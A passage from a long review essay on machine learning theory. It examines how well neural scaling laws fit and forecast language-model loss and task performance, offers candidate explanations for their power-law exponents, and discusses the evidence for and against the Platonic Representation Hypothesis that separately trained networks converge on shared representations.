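| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 0.045 | 0.078 |
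| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.97 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.91 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 2.02 | 0.044 | 0.025 |

The fits give almost the same estimate of the benefit of adding parameters, but their estimates of the benefit of adding data differ by a factor of three. The floor and the data exponent are hard to estimate separately, because a higher floor leaves less of the loss for the data term to explain. A theorist who wants to explain the data exponent of language models therefore has to choose between 0.28 and 0.46, even though both values come from the same experiments.

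More careful fitting doesn't always remove the ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard procedure to fit the 2022 formula to four sets of training runs from earlier work, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, equally good fits gave estimates of the computation needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But on artificial data, they found two fits within 1% of the best possible whose estimates still differed by a factor of 75.

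These factors sound worse than they are, because the curves are so flat. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1% takes about twice the computation. A small error in the predicted loss therefore corresponds to a large error in the computation predicted to reach a given loss.

### Forecasts made before training

A stricter test is to publish a forecast before training the model. The Marin Community, which develops language models in the open, did this in 2026 with its Delphi models. According to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the group predicted the final loss of a run with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens to within 0.2%, based on runs that used 300 times less computation.

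Scaling laws also work outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits the same kind of formula to networks trained on data from particle physics. It then tests the formula on five more networks, trained afterwards with up to 113 times the computation of the largest network in the fit. The worst prediction was off by 0.66%. It is hard to think of a comparable result for an ecosystem or a national economy.

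Other tests went less well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) applies the 2022 formula to data from the original experiments. The formula fitted the full data set well, including the runs that used the most computation. When fitted only to runs that used little computation, it poorly predicted runs that used 50 times as much, and its predictions got worse as the gap grew. On Delphi's seven largest runs, *Meta Models* (2026) reports an average error of 0.018 nats for the group's own forecast, but 0.149 nats for the standard 2022 formula fitted to the smaller runs.

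Delphi used a fixed recipe to set the size, the learning rate and the other choices for any given amount of computation. Its law describes what happens when the recipe is followed at a larger scale. Scaling up is a real intervention, and the law still held, but other conditions stayed much the same. This is a bit like measuring how Haavelmo's accelerator pedal affects a car's speed on a flat, dry road and then driving much faster on the same road.

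The 2022 formula covers more ground, since it is supposed to hold for any combination of size and data, and here it has a definite flaw. Because it adds separate terms for N and D, it implies that ten times the parameters would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.045 however much text the model had read. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on 404 training runs and found that extra parameters help more when there are more data. The formula was accurate in the middle of the range but went wrong in a regular way at the edges, for small models with a lot of data and large models with little. Videau and colleagues added one constant, k:

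L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the 2022 formula. Other values of k let size and data interact, as in a combined formula that Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020. On three runs well beyond the range of the fit, the new formula reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another data set, it reduced the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

Even the improved formula assumes that data are plentiful and that the network is trained on each piece of text about once. A large enough network starts to memorise a small training set, and its test loss rises, whereas in the formula adding parameters always lowers the loss. The 2022 formula also gives an infinite loss for a network trained on no data, although a network that assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of only about 10.8.

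### What changes the exponents

The exponents matter more to a theory than the other constants. A new training method that lowers A or B saves a fixed proportion of the compute, but one that raises an exponent saves a proportion that grows with scale. Researchers disagree about which of these happens when they change the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates.

The most common optimizer is AdamW, and a newer one, Muon, usually reaches the same loss with less computation. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives a size exponent of 0.156 and a data exponent of 0.280 for AdamW, against 0.186 and 0.207 for Muon. If these figures are right, Muon should become the worse choice at about 7 billion parameters. But *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) finds almost the same exponent for computation,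 about 0.05, with AdamW, Muon and a variant of Muon. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much computation as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the variant, so the curve moved down without becoming steeper. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a similar conflict among earlier results. In one large experiment Muon needed 52% of AdamW's computation, while in another its advantage had shrunk to a factor of 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters.

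Given the refits of the Chinchilla data, the different exponents for AdamW and Muon are weak evidence that the optimizer affects the exponents. Each comes from a fit with five constants, in which different exponents can offset a change in the estimated loss floor (1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon). The matching exponents of 0.05 come from a formula without a floor, and leaving it out could hide a real difference. It seems fairly safe to say that good optimizers change the exponents much less than they change the compute needed to reach a given loss.

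The kind of data probably matters more. In Han and colleagues' experiments, only alterations that destroyed information changed the shape of the curves much. Even a single training set contains many kinds of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), which draws on 255 models, fits a separate power law to the gap in loss between kinds of text, such as regional forms of English. A model can start worse on one kind but improve on it faster, so the smooth overall curve is an average of curves with different slopes.

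### Loss and performance on particular tasks

People who use language models want to know whether a model can answer questions or write working programs, and they rarely care about its loss. But these abilities are much harder to predict than loss.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined models that another team had tested on 46 tasks. On 18 of the tasks, or 39%, performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28 it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to tell. The share of predictable tasks would probably be higher for larger models. The original team had used only 17 of the tasks for its forecasts, because a trend shows only when models score above chance and its models had at most 6.9 billion parameters.

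Small choices can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, relating each model's loss to its performance on a test of common sense. The two kinds of model followed the same curve when they measured loss on web pages, but one kind looked much better than the other when they measured it on computer code. Of ten tasks that two research teams both used, three behaved differently in their experiments, although the teams used some of the same training data. On one task, performance followed a clean trend for one team but rose and fell for the other.

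Some of the irregularity comes from the way people score the tasks. Rylan Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that a sudden jump in ability can result from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 0.8 it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 0.95, 60%. The per-token probability rises steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Likewise, the Delphi models' scores stayed near chance below about 10²¹ operations, while the probabilities they gave to the correct answers improved smoothly. Lourie and colleagues accept that choosing a better scoring method sometimes removes a jump, but cite other cases where the jump remained.

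Ethan Caballero and others proposed a more flexible formula in 2023, which they called a broken neural scaling law. It joins several power laws smoothly together. With one break it is:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

The exponent is c₀ well below the break at x = d and c₀ + c₁ well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. The formula can describe many curves that a simple power law can't, including ones that change direction. But if the break lies beyond the largest model anyone has trained, the data usually contain little or no information about d or c₁. A formula that can fit almost any curve afterwards barely counts as a law in the sense used here, because we can't use it to predict where the old relation will stop holding.

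More recent forecasts of task performance are better, though still much less accurate than forecasts of loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a simple formula predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than those it was fitted to. Its average error was within three percentage points, slightly better than a broken law's. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds that forecasts on one benchmark were useful only when the largest model in the fit used at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to extrapolate the scores instead of using a fixed formula. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard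 S-shaped curve. This is useful to engineers, but nobody can explain the network's forecasts or why the fixed formulas fit.

The survey *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design and the way they divide text into tokens. This regularity is promising, and it suggests that much of the difficulty in predicting abilities from loss arises when the training data change.

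### Why the loss might follow a power law

The best-known explanation makes precise the idea that a network learns the most important patterns in its data first. Eric Michaud and others developed a version of it in 2023. Number the patterns from the most to the least important, and suppose that learning pattern i lowers the loss by i^−(1+a), where a is greater than zero. A network of size N has room for the first N patterns and learns those. The loss that remains above the floor is the sum over all the patterns it has not learned:

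Σ i^−(1+a) for i > N ≈ ∫ x^−(1+a) dx from N to ∞ = N^−a / a

So the loss falls as a power law in the size of the network, and the exponent comes from the data. If a is 0.5, for example, a network that has learned 100 patterns could still reduce its loss by about 0.2, and one that has learned 400 could reduce it by about 0.1.

A similar argument covers the amount of data. Suppose that pattern i appears with frequency proportional to i^−(1+a), and that a network needs a certain number of examples of a pattern to learn it. From D examples, it can then learn roughly the first D^(1/(1+a)) patterns. Substituting this for N gives a loss that falls as D^(−a/(1+a)).

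*Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the same relation and compares it with measurements. For five data distributions, the predicted data exponents ranged from 0.231 to 0.524 and the measured ones from 0.240 to 0.550, with an average error of about 0.015. The account therefore predicts the exponents well when the frequencies of the patterns are known.

Nobody has a list of the patterns in ordinary text, but the account can still be checked because it predicts one exponent from the other. If the size exponent a is 0.35, the data exponent should be 0.35/1.35, or about 0.26. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, 0.34 and 0.28, fit this quite well. The corrected data exponent of 0.37 doesn't fit, and 0.46 is even further off. The account could be changed to assume that the number of patterns a network can learn is some other power of N, but then someone would have to measure that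 power, and the account would predict less.

Physicists often state the idea in terms of the directions in which data vary. A collection of photographs varies a lot in overall brightness, less in the position of large shapes and very little in most fine details. If the strengths of these variations fall off as a power law, the loss of a sufficiently simple network will too. IAIFI, an institute for research on AI and physics, summarizes this version and adds that network size and data are best increased in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised. The mathematics is exact for some solvable networks with fixed features, but not for language models.

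### Rival explanations

Another derivation of power laws starts from the dimension of the data and doesn't assume a ranking of patterns. A photograph of a face may consist of a million numbers, but if faces vary in only d ways, the photographs lie on a d-dimensional surface. Suppose a network with N parameters divides this surface into about N cells, each about N^(−1/d) wide, and fits a straight approximation in each. For a smooth function, the error is roughly proportional to the square of the width, so the squared error is roughly proportional to N^(−4/d). If d is 4, doubling N halves the squared error, but if d is 40, halving it takes about a thousand times as many parameters. The exponent still depends on the data, but on the number of ways they vary instead of the frequency of patterns. However, d is hard to measure for text, and the derivation applies most naturally to smooth numerical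 functions.

Another explanation is superposition. A network often has to represent many more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and interfere. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m on average. If this interference causes most of the error, doubling the network's width should roughly halve the error, regardless of how often each feature occurs.

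The parameter count N of a language model is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width. If the error from limited width falls as one over the width, and the error from limited depth falls as one over the depth, it is best to increase both in proportion. The parameter count then grows as the cube of the width, so the loss falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to the size exponents of 0.34 and 0.35 in the Chinchilla fits.

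*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) generalizes this into the hypothesis that the exponents for language models are fixed at about one third, and that changes in design or data affect only the coefficients. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) supports part of it with a very simple model, a single layer that learns to imitate another. The seven optimizers tested reduced the loss at different speeds during a run, but once the learning rate was adjusted to suit the amount of data, the best achievable loss fell as about D^(−1/3) with all of them. The hypothesis is still far from established, because a one-layer model is very different from a language model and the data exponents in the Chinchilla fits range from 0.28 to 0.46. It does have the advantage of being testable, since it would be refuted if changing the data clearly changed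 the exponent.

### Predicting an exponent from text

The opposite idea, that the exponent depends on the data and one can work it out from them, has had a fairly good test. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, begin with the fact that words far apart in a text tell us less about each other than words close together. They measured how the strongest correlation between tokens n places apart weakens with distance, and found that it falls roughly as n^(−β). (This β has nothing to do with the one in the 2022 formula.) In a training set of P tokens, random variation produces false correlations with a strength of about P^(−1/2). A network can learn to use a distant token only if the real correlation is stronger than this noise:

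n^(−β) > P^(−1/2), so n < P^(1/(2β))

More data therefore let the network use earlier and earlier words. Cagnetta and colleagues found that uncertainty about the next token falls roughly as n^(−γ), where n is the number of previous tokens the predictor can see. Substituting the longest usable distance for n gives a loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the prediction was 0.141 ± 0.025. The exponents measured by training networks on different amounts of text agreed with both predictions within the margins of error over most of the range. The theory also correctly predicted that the curves for different values of n would coincide after rescaling, which is a harder test than matching one number.

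This is about as close as anyone has come to predicting a language model's exponent from its data, but it still required training some networks first. Counting the word sequences directly would take far too much text, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from how the loss of networks trained on the most data depends on the number of preceding words. The argument isn't circular, because the exponent they were predicting describes how loss depends on the amount of training data. Several kinds of network gave nearly the same γ, as they should if it is a property of the text.

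The theory also assumes that the network quickly learns to make good use of the words within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for networks with fixed features. They think a broad class of deep networks may share the same exponents on any given data set and differ only in the coefficients, so their theory leaves some things for a theory of training to explain.

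This result doesn't settle whether the exponent is one third everywhere. The two predicted exponents differ by only about one and a half times their combined margin of error. Both are well below one third, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their curves without subtracting a floor, which lowers the exponents. A better test would use several data sets with very different statistics and estimate the floor separately for each.

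The theory covers only the case where data are the limiting resource, so it gives no exponent for network size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power laws in networks trained on random walks through artificial graphs, where the data had no explicit power-law structure. Power laws in text therefore can't be the only possible source. In the experiments on stories and Wikipedia, the networks could use only a few tens of preceding tokens. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism sets the exponent for those models.

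## Whether different networks converge on the same representations

Two networks with the same loss may still represent their inputs quite differently. This is harder to test than a scaling law because researchers have not agreed on how to measure how similar two representations are, and the answer depends heavily on the measure.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, which here correspond to photographs and sentences. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text would both recover the same underlying structure of the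 world, given enough size and data.

In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi found some evidence that different networks learn similar representations. They joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another, with a linear map in between. The combined network worked well even when the two had learned from different sets of photographs, and early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. However, a linear map can stretch and skew a representation, so this shows that the representations are compatible, not that they are the same.

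Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world. Suppose the world is a series of separate events, and each event produces its own unique image and its own unique sentence. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. The best such network gives observations a and b a similarity, up to a constant, of

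log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two make up a nearby pair. If a and b each account for 10% of observations and the pair for 4% of nearby pairs, the ratio is 0.04/0.01 = 4 and the similarity is about 1.39. It would be zero if they occurred together only as often as chance predicts. These probabilities are properties of the events, so they are the same for images and for sentences, and both networks end up with the same similarities.

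The proof depends on events and observations matching one to one. Real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to express in a photograph. Huh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that two networks will agree only to the extent that their data contain the same information.

### Two ways to measure similarity

Researchers put the same items through two networks and check whether items with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. To compare an image network with a language model, they use captioned photographs, giving the photographs to the image network and the captions to the language model.

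One measure of similarity is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each item, the researcher lists the k closest items in each network and calculates the fraction that appears on both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all items. For example, if an image network and a language model have two of their ten nearest neighbours in common for a picture of a lighthouse, the fraction for that picture is 0.2.

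The other common measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Each network gives a table K of the similarities between all pairs of items, calculated by multiplying their representations number by number and adding the results. After subtracting the averages from the rows and columns, one computes

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j)·K_B(i, j) / √( Σ K_A(i, j)² · Σ K_B(i, j)² )

where the sums run over all pairs i and j. This is much like a correlation between the two tables, and it equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Both measures run from 0 to 1, but they respond to different things. Squaring every distance in one network would leave every list of neighbours unchanged, but would usually lower CKA.

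### The original results

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks. The ones that did best on a range of visual tasks had fairly similar representations, while weak networks differed both from the strong ones and from one another.

They then compared image networks with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, measuring how far each item's ten nearest neighbours matched between the two networks. For each pair of networks, they tried every combination of layers and kept the highest score. The match with image networks increased roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted text. Longer, more detailed captions also increased the match.

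The highest score was only 0.16, so even the best-matched networks shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. The choice of measure also mattered, since they had seen only a weak trend with CKA and relied on neighbours instead, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues note in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026).

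### Why unrelated networks score above zero

If two networks produce unrelated random numbers for every item, their similarity should be zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead gives them a positive score, which rises with the width of the networks.

Over n items, the outputs of two units, one from each network, will be slightly correlated by accident, and the square of this correlation averages 1/(n − 1). If each network has d units, there are d² such pairs, and the squares add up to d²/(n − 1). CKA divides this total by a measure of how much each network varies in itself, which is about d. This leaves a baseline of d/(n − 1), or roughly d/n. When d is not small compared with n, the divisor grows as well, and the baseline for purely random numbers is about d/(n + d).

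With 1,024 items, two random networks of width 256 should score about 256/(256 + 1,024) = 0.20, and two of width 4,096 should score about 4,096/(4,096 + 1,024) = 0.80. The wider networks score higher because random points in a space with thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart. Each network's table of similarities between items therefore contains little except each item's similarity to itself, and those entries match in the two tables.

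Real representations vary mainly in fewer directions than they have units, which lowers the baseline. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average for any two representations when the items of one are randomly reordered. This average is √(r_A·r_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and r_A and r_B are the effective numbers of directions in which the two representations vary. If both vary equally in 100 directions, the baseline for 1,024 items is 100/1,023, or about 0.10.

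The baseline for neighbours is much lower and does not depend on width. If two neighbour lists are unrelated, each of the k items on one has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, this is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. The 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported is low on a scale from 0 to 1 but about sixteen times this baseline.

Taking the highest score across all pairs of layers inflates the scores further. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be well above the average. This excess grows slowly, at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, and it is smaller when neighbouring layers resemble each other. However, larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores would rise with size even if they were no more alike. That rise could easily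 be mistaken for convergence.

### Correcting the scores

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items. They match each photograph with a random caption, keep the networks as they are, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After a few hundred shuffles they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the real score is s, the corrected score is

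(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. A raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 hardly changes, and becomes 0.14.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language models and image networks, using the same Wikipedia images as the original work. It lowered the correlation between a language model's quality and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, which depends on how closely a rotation can align the two representations, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the overlap of ten nearest neighbours, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.84. A comparison of language models with video networks gave a similar result.

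All 204 pairs still showed global similarity, with CKA scores significantly above those for shuffled captions. But the tendency for better models to score higher had mostly disappeared, and that tendency was the part of the evidence that suggested the networks were converging on the same representations.

The networks also agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It holds only that networks converge on the same local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are near each other, and not that they converge on the same overall geometry. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because networks with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours.

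### Whether the correction removes too much

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction can itself make convergence disappear. The threshold is set by the highest chance score among all pairs of layers. That score usually comes from the layers that vary in the most directions, which may not be the layers where the two networks are most alike. For example, a small model with a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30 would have a corrected score of 0.29, while a larger model with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 would have a corrected score of 0.20. The larger model would score lower after the correction, perhaps because its threshold came from a layer that had nothing to do with its raw score.

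The test used four families of language models. The table gives the correlation between a model's size and its CKA score with image networks, using the highest score over all layers.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance baseline. In the other families, the baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance at the middle or end of each network, the correction did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their evidence is limited because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each.

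The two groups also got different results for a version of CKA designed to have a baseline of zero. Its trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after the correction by Gröger and colleagues, but Shi and colleagues found that it changed by at most 0.06. Some of the difference may be because Shi and colleagues calculated trends within each family, whereas Gröger and colleagues pooled all the models.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) raises another doubt about the role of width. The baseline calculated for random numbers may be a poor guide to real networks, whose representations are highly structured. In a wider network, the directions of different features have room to overlap less, which could make its representation genuinely more like those of other wide networks. This is a fair objection to explaining the whole effect of width by random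 numbers, but a weaker one to the correction itself, because the shuffled scores come from the real representations.

The trends can also depend on how the representations are prepared, which may be more troubling for both hypotheses. Before comparing representations, Huh and colleagues trimmed the most extreme internal values and then scaled every representation to the same length. When Shi and colleagues scaled without trimming, the correlation between size and CKA for the middle layers of BLOOMZ models went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the correlation between size and neighbour similarity went from 0.84 to −0.92. Trimming may be justified, since a few huge values can dominate every similarity. But the neighbour trend, which the shuffling barely changed, evidently does not hold under every reasonable way of preparing the data.

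### How detailed the agreement is

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the closest 1%, which is not very local. Koepke and colleagues point out that with so few items, two networks may give an item the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. With millions of captioned photographs, the networks may give different neighbours that are both sensible. An image network may place a picture of a car next to one of a car in the same pose, while a language model places its caption next to one about the same make of car.

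Increasing the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million reduced the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours between an image network and a language model from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower score is still far above chance, but at that level the networks shared only about one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the larger number of items does not explain the fall by itself. When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the number of items, the agreement between image and language networks held steady as the sets grew.

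Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly due to scale, since the ten items nearest to a given one are much closer to it when drawn from 15 million than from a thousand. When they increased the number of photographs from 256 to 16,384 in their own test, the overlap between image networks and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap among copies of one small language model that started from different random parameters hardly changed. They are right that scores from different scales are not comparable. But two networks with the same representation would score 1 at every scale, so the collapse still counts against the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis.

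Poor captions do not seem to fully explain why image and language networks agree less than two image networks do. Koepke and colleagues had a language model write detailed descriptions of photographs from a standard set, then compared how networks ranked the distances between all pairs. Longer descriptions increased the agreement between image and language networks, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. At that length, it was still only 51–58% of the agreement between two image networks. On CKA, a measure that gives more weight to broad differences between kinds of object, it reached 83–92%.

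They also checked whether the original trend had continued in newer models. It partly continued when they judged language models by how well they predicted text or by a test of common sense. When they used tests of knowledge and reasoning instead, recent models matched image networks no better than the strongest models in the original trend did, and the match scores seemed to level off. They used only one family of image networks, and better ones might raise the limit, although the scores levelled off with all four sizes they tried.

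### Relations and distances

The results may be better explained by whether a measure uses numerical similarities than by whether it is local or global. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the neighbour measure depends only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on numerical similarities. Because the two measures differ in this way as well as in scale, separating the two differences required a global measure that ignores distances.

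Researchers compared networks using the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. After correction for chance, this score generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap does. The tree score and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 across 204 pairs of networks.

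They then required distances to agree too. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp( −|log(D_A/D_B)| / τ )

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale, and τ here sets how much mismatch to tolerate. If τ is 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one network gets a weight of about 0.39. At that setting the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. With τ at 0.01, both fell to about 6%. Any such requirement will lower the scores, but it also weakened their rise with model size. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are related, at both small and large scales, much more than on distances.

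The global half of this conclusion is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues calculated that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that image and language networks shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score for k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but their agreement showed no established trend with size. The contrast between relations and distances does not depend on the tree, and it agrees with what Gröger and colleagues found for neighbours.

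### What networks share before training

Networks may score as similar partly because of their design, although a high similarity score is usually taken as a sign of what they have learned. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. The trained models had an average CKA similarity score of 0.612, while untrained versions with random parameters scored 0.864.

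These are raw scores, and with only 800 problems and representations thousands of numbers long, the baseline could be high. But untrained models also had a higher overlap of neighbours than trained ones (0.592 against 0.435), and width does not inflate that measure. An untrained language model mixes the words of a problem more or less at random, so problems with similar wording or layout will probably remain close together afterwards. Training then makes each model sensitive to different features.

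Usama and Chang conclude that training pushes models apart and that much of their similarity comes from their shared architecture. This is a strong objection to treating a high raw similarity score between two language models as evidence of a common model of the world. It is a weaker objection to the claim that trained models become more alike as they improve, because similarity could fall early in training and then rise with model size. A comparison of untrained and fully trained models would not show this.

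They also found that the resemblance was mostly in the early processing of a problem. The average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a model's internal numbers could be used to predict whether it would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that. On three of the four tests, models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right, although the difference was tiny on one of these tests. The mathematics test showed the reverse. If convergence came from an increasingly accurate model of reality, one would expect the mathematics result on all four tests.

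Architecture can't easily explain the agreement between representations of images and text. Shuffling the captions changes neither network, but it reduces the agreement to the baseline. Any agreement above the baseline must therefore depend on what a photograph and its caption have in common.

### Training, data or the world

The training method can also determine whether two networks' representations match. Shi and colleagues showed this with a simple network that learns to reproduce its input. As with the earlier two-weight network, stretching its representation doesn't change its output if the last layer undoes the stretch. In ordinary training, the random starting weights determine how much stretching remains. At every sample size, none of the 48 pairs of networks matched on neighbours or on CKA within the chosen tolerance. With a small penalty on large weights, the pairs matched reliably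 once each network had 4,096 training examples.

Changing the training method made these networks converge, but adding more data did not. A theory of training predicted this, though its predictions were only partly successful for more realistic image networks. Some of those networks agreed on neighbours even without the penalty, although the theory had suggested they would not.

Shi and colleagues also proved, for another simple model, that two training objectives can produce networks that order all distances the same way but differ in the distances themselves. This would explain why neighbour-based measures show a closer match than CKA does. But when they allowed for such an order-preserving distortion between real image and language networks, it accounted for only about 0.1% of the mismatch beyond what a straight-line fit explained. Most of the mismatch therefore arises because the networks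 differ in which items are closer together.

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation based on the data. They suppose that each object has a small number of attributes, and that every good network represents an object as a weighted sum of directions for its attributes, plus some noise. Two objects with many attributes in common will then be neighbours in every network, though their exact distance can vary because each network has its own weights and directions. The noise should be smaller for things that occur often in the training data, and in their experiments language models' representations matched better for common words than for rare ones. The mismatch was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, just as the error in an average usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

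Shared attributes could come from the world or from the way people describe it. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near one another in photographs, and did the same with colour words in text. Both arrangements resembled the layout of colours in human vision, which is good evidence that images and text contain some of the same structure. But people choose what to photograph and write about, and much of the data for both kinds of network comes from the internet. Koepke and colleagues would expect such overlapping data to produce agreement on broad categories. Huh and colleagues mention that AI researchers often aim for systems that resemble humans, which could also make networks more alike.

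Training data affect how similar networks' representations are. Image networks trained on photographs with captions matched language models better than other image networks did. They matched less well after being trained further to classify photographs. Usama and Chang also cite earlier work that identified overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similarity.

The inference from shared statistics to a shared reality is weaker. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the table of probabilities in the idealised proof is not a representation, so networks' representations can't be converging to it. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the alignment may come from accidental correlations. The shuffling test makes pure accident an unlikely explanation for the alignment that remains after correction, but it can't show whether that alignment reflects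 facts about the world or habits that photographers and writers share.

The evidence best supports the claim that networks trained on different kinds of data agree, well above chance, on which things are broadly similar. Among the models tested so far, better ones have often agreed more. Agreement between image and text models most likely comes from the common structure of their data, while shared architecture contributes a good deal to the similarity between language models. There is little evidence that networks are approaching one detailed representation. No one has found a formula that uses two new networks' data, size and training to predict how much they will agree, as scaling laws predict loss.

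## Whether the same features and circuits recur across networks

Two networks can represent the same photographs as similar without sharing any internal parts. To explain networks part by part, researchers need the same features and circuits to appear in separately trained networks. Whether they do depends partly on how researchers measure similarity, as it did for whole representations, and partly on what they count as a part.

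### The universality claim

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, these features connect into circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. The third is the universality claim. They modelled the list on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

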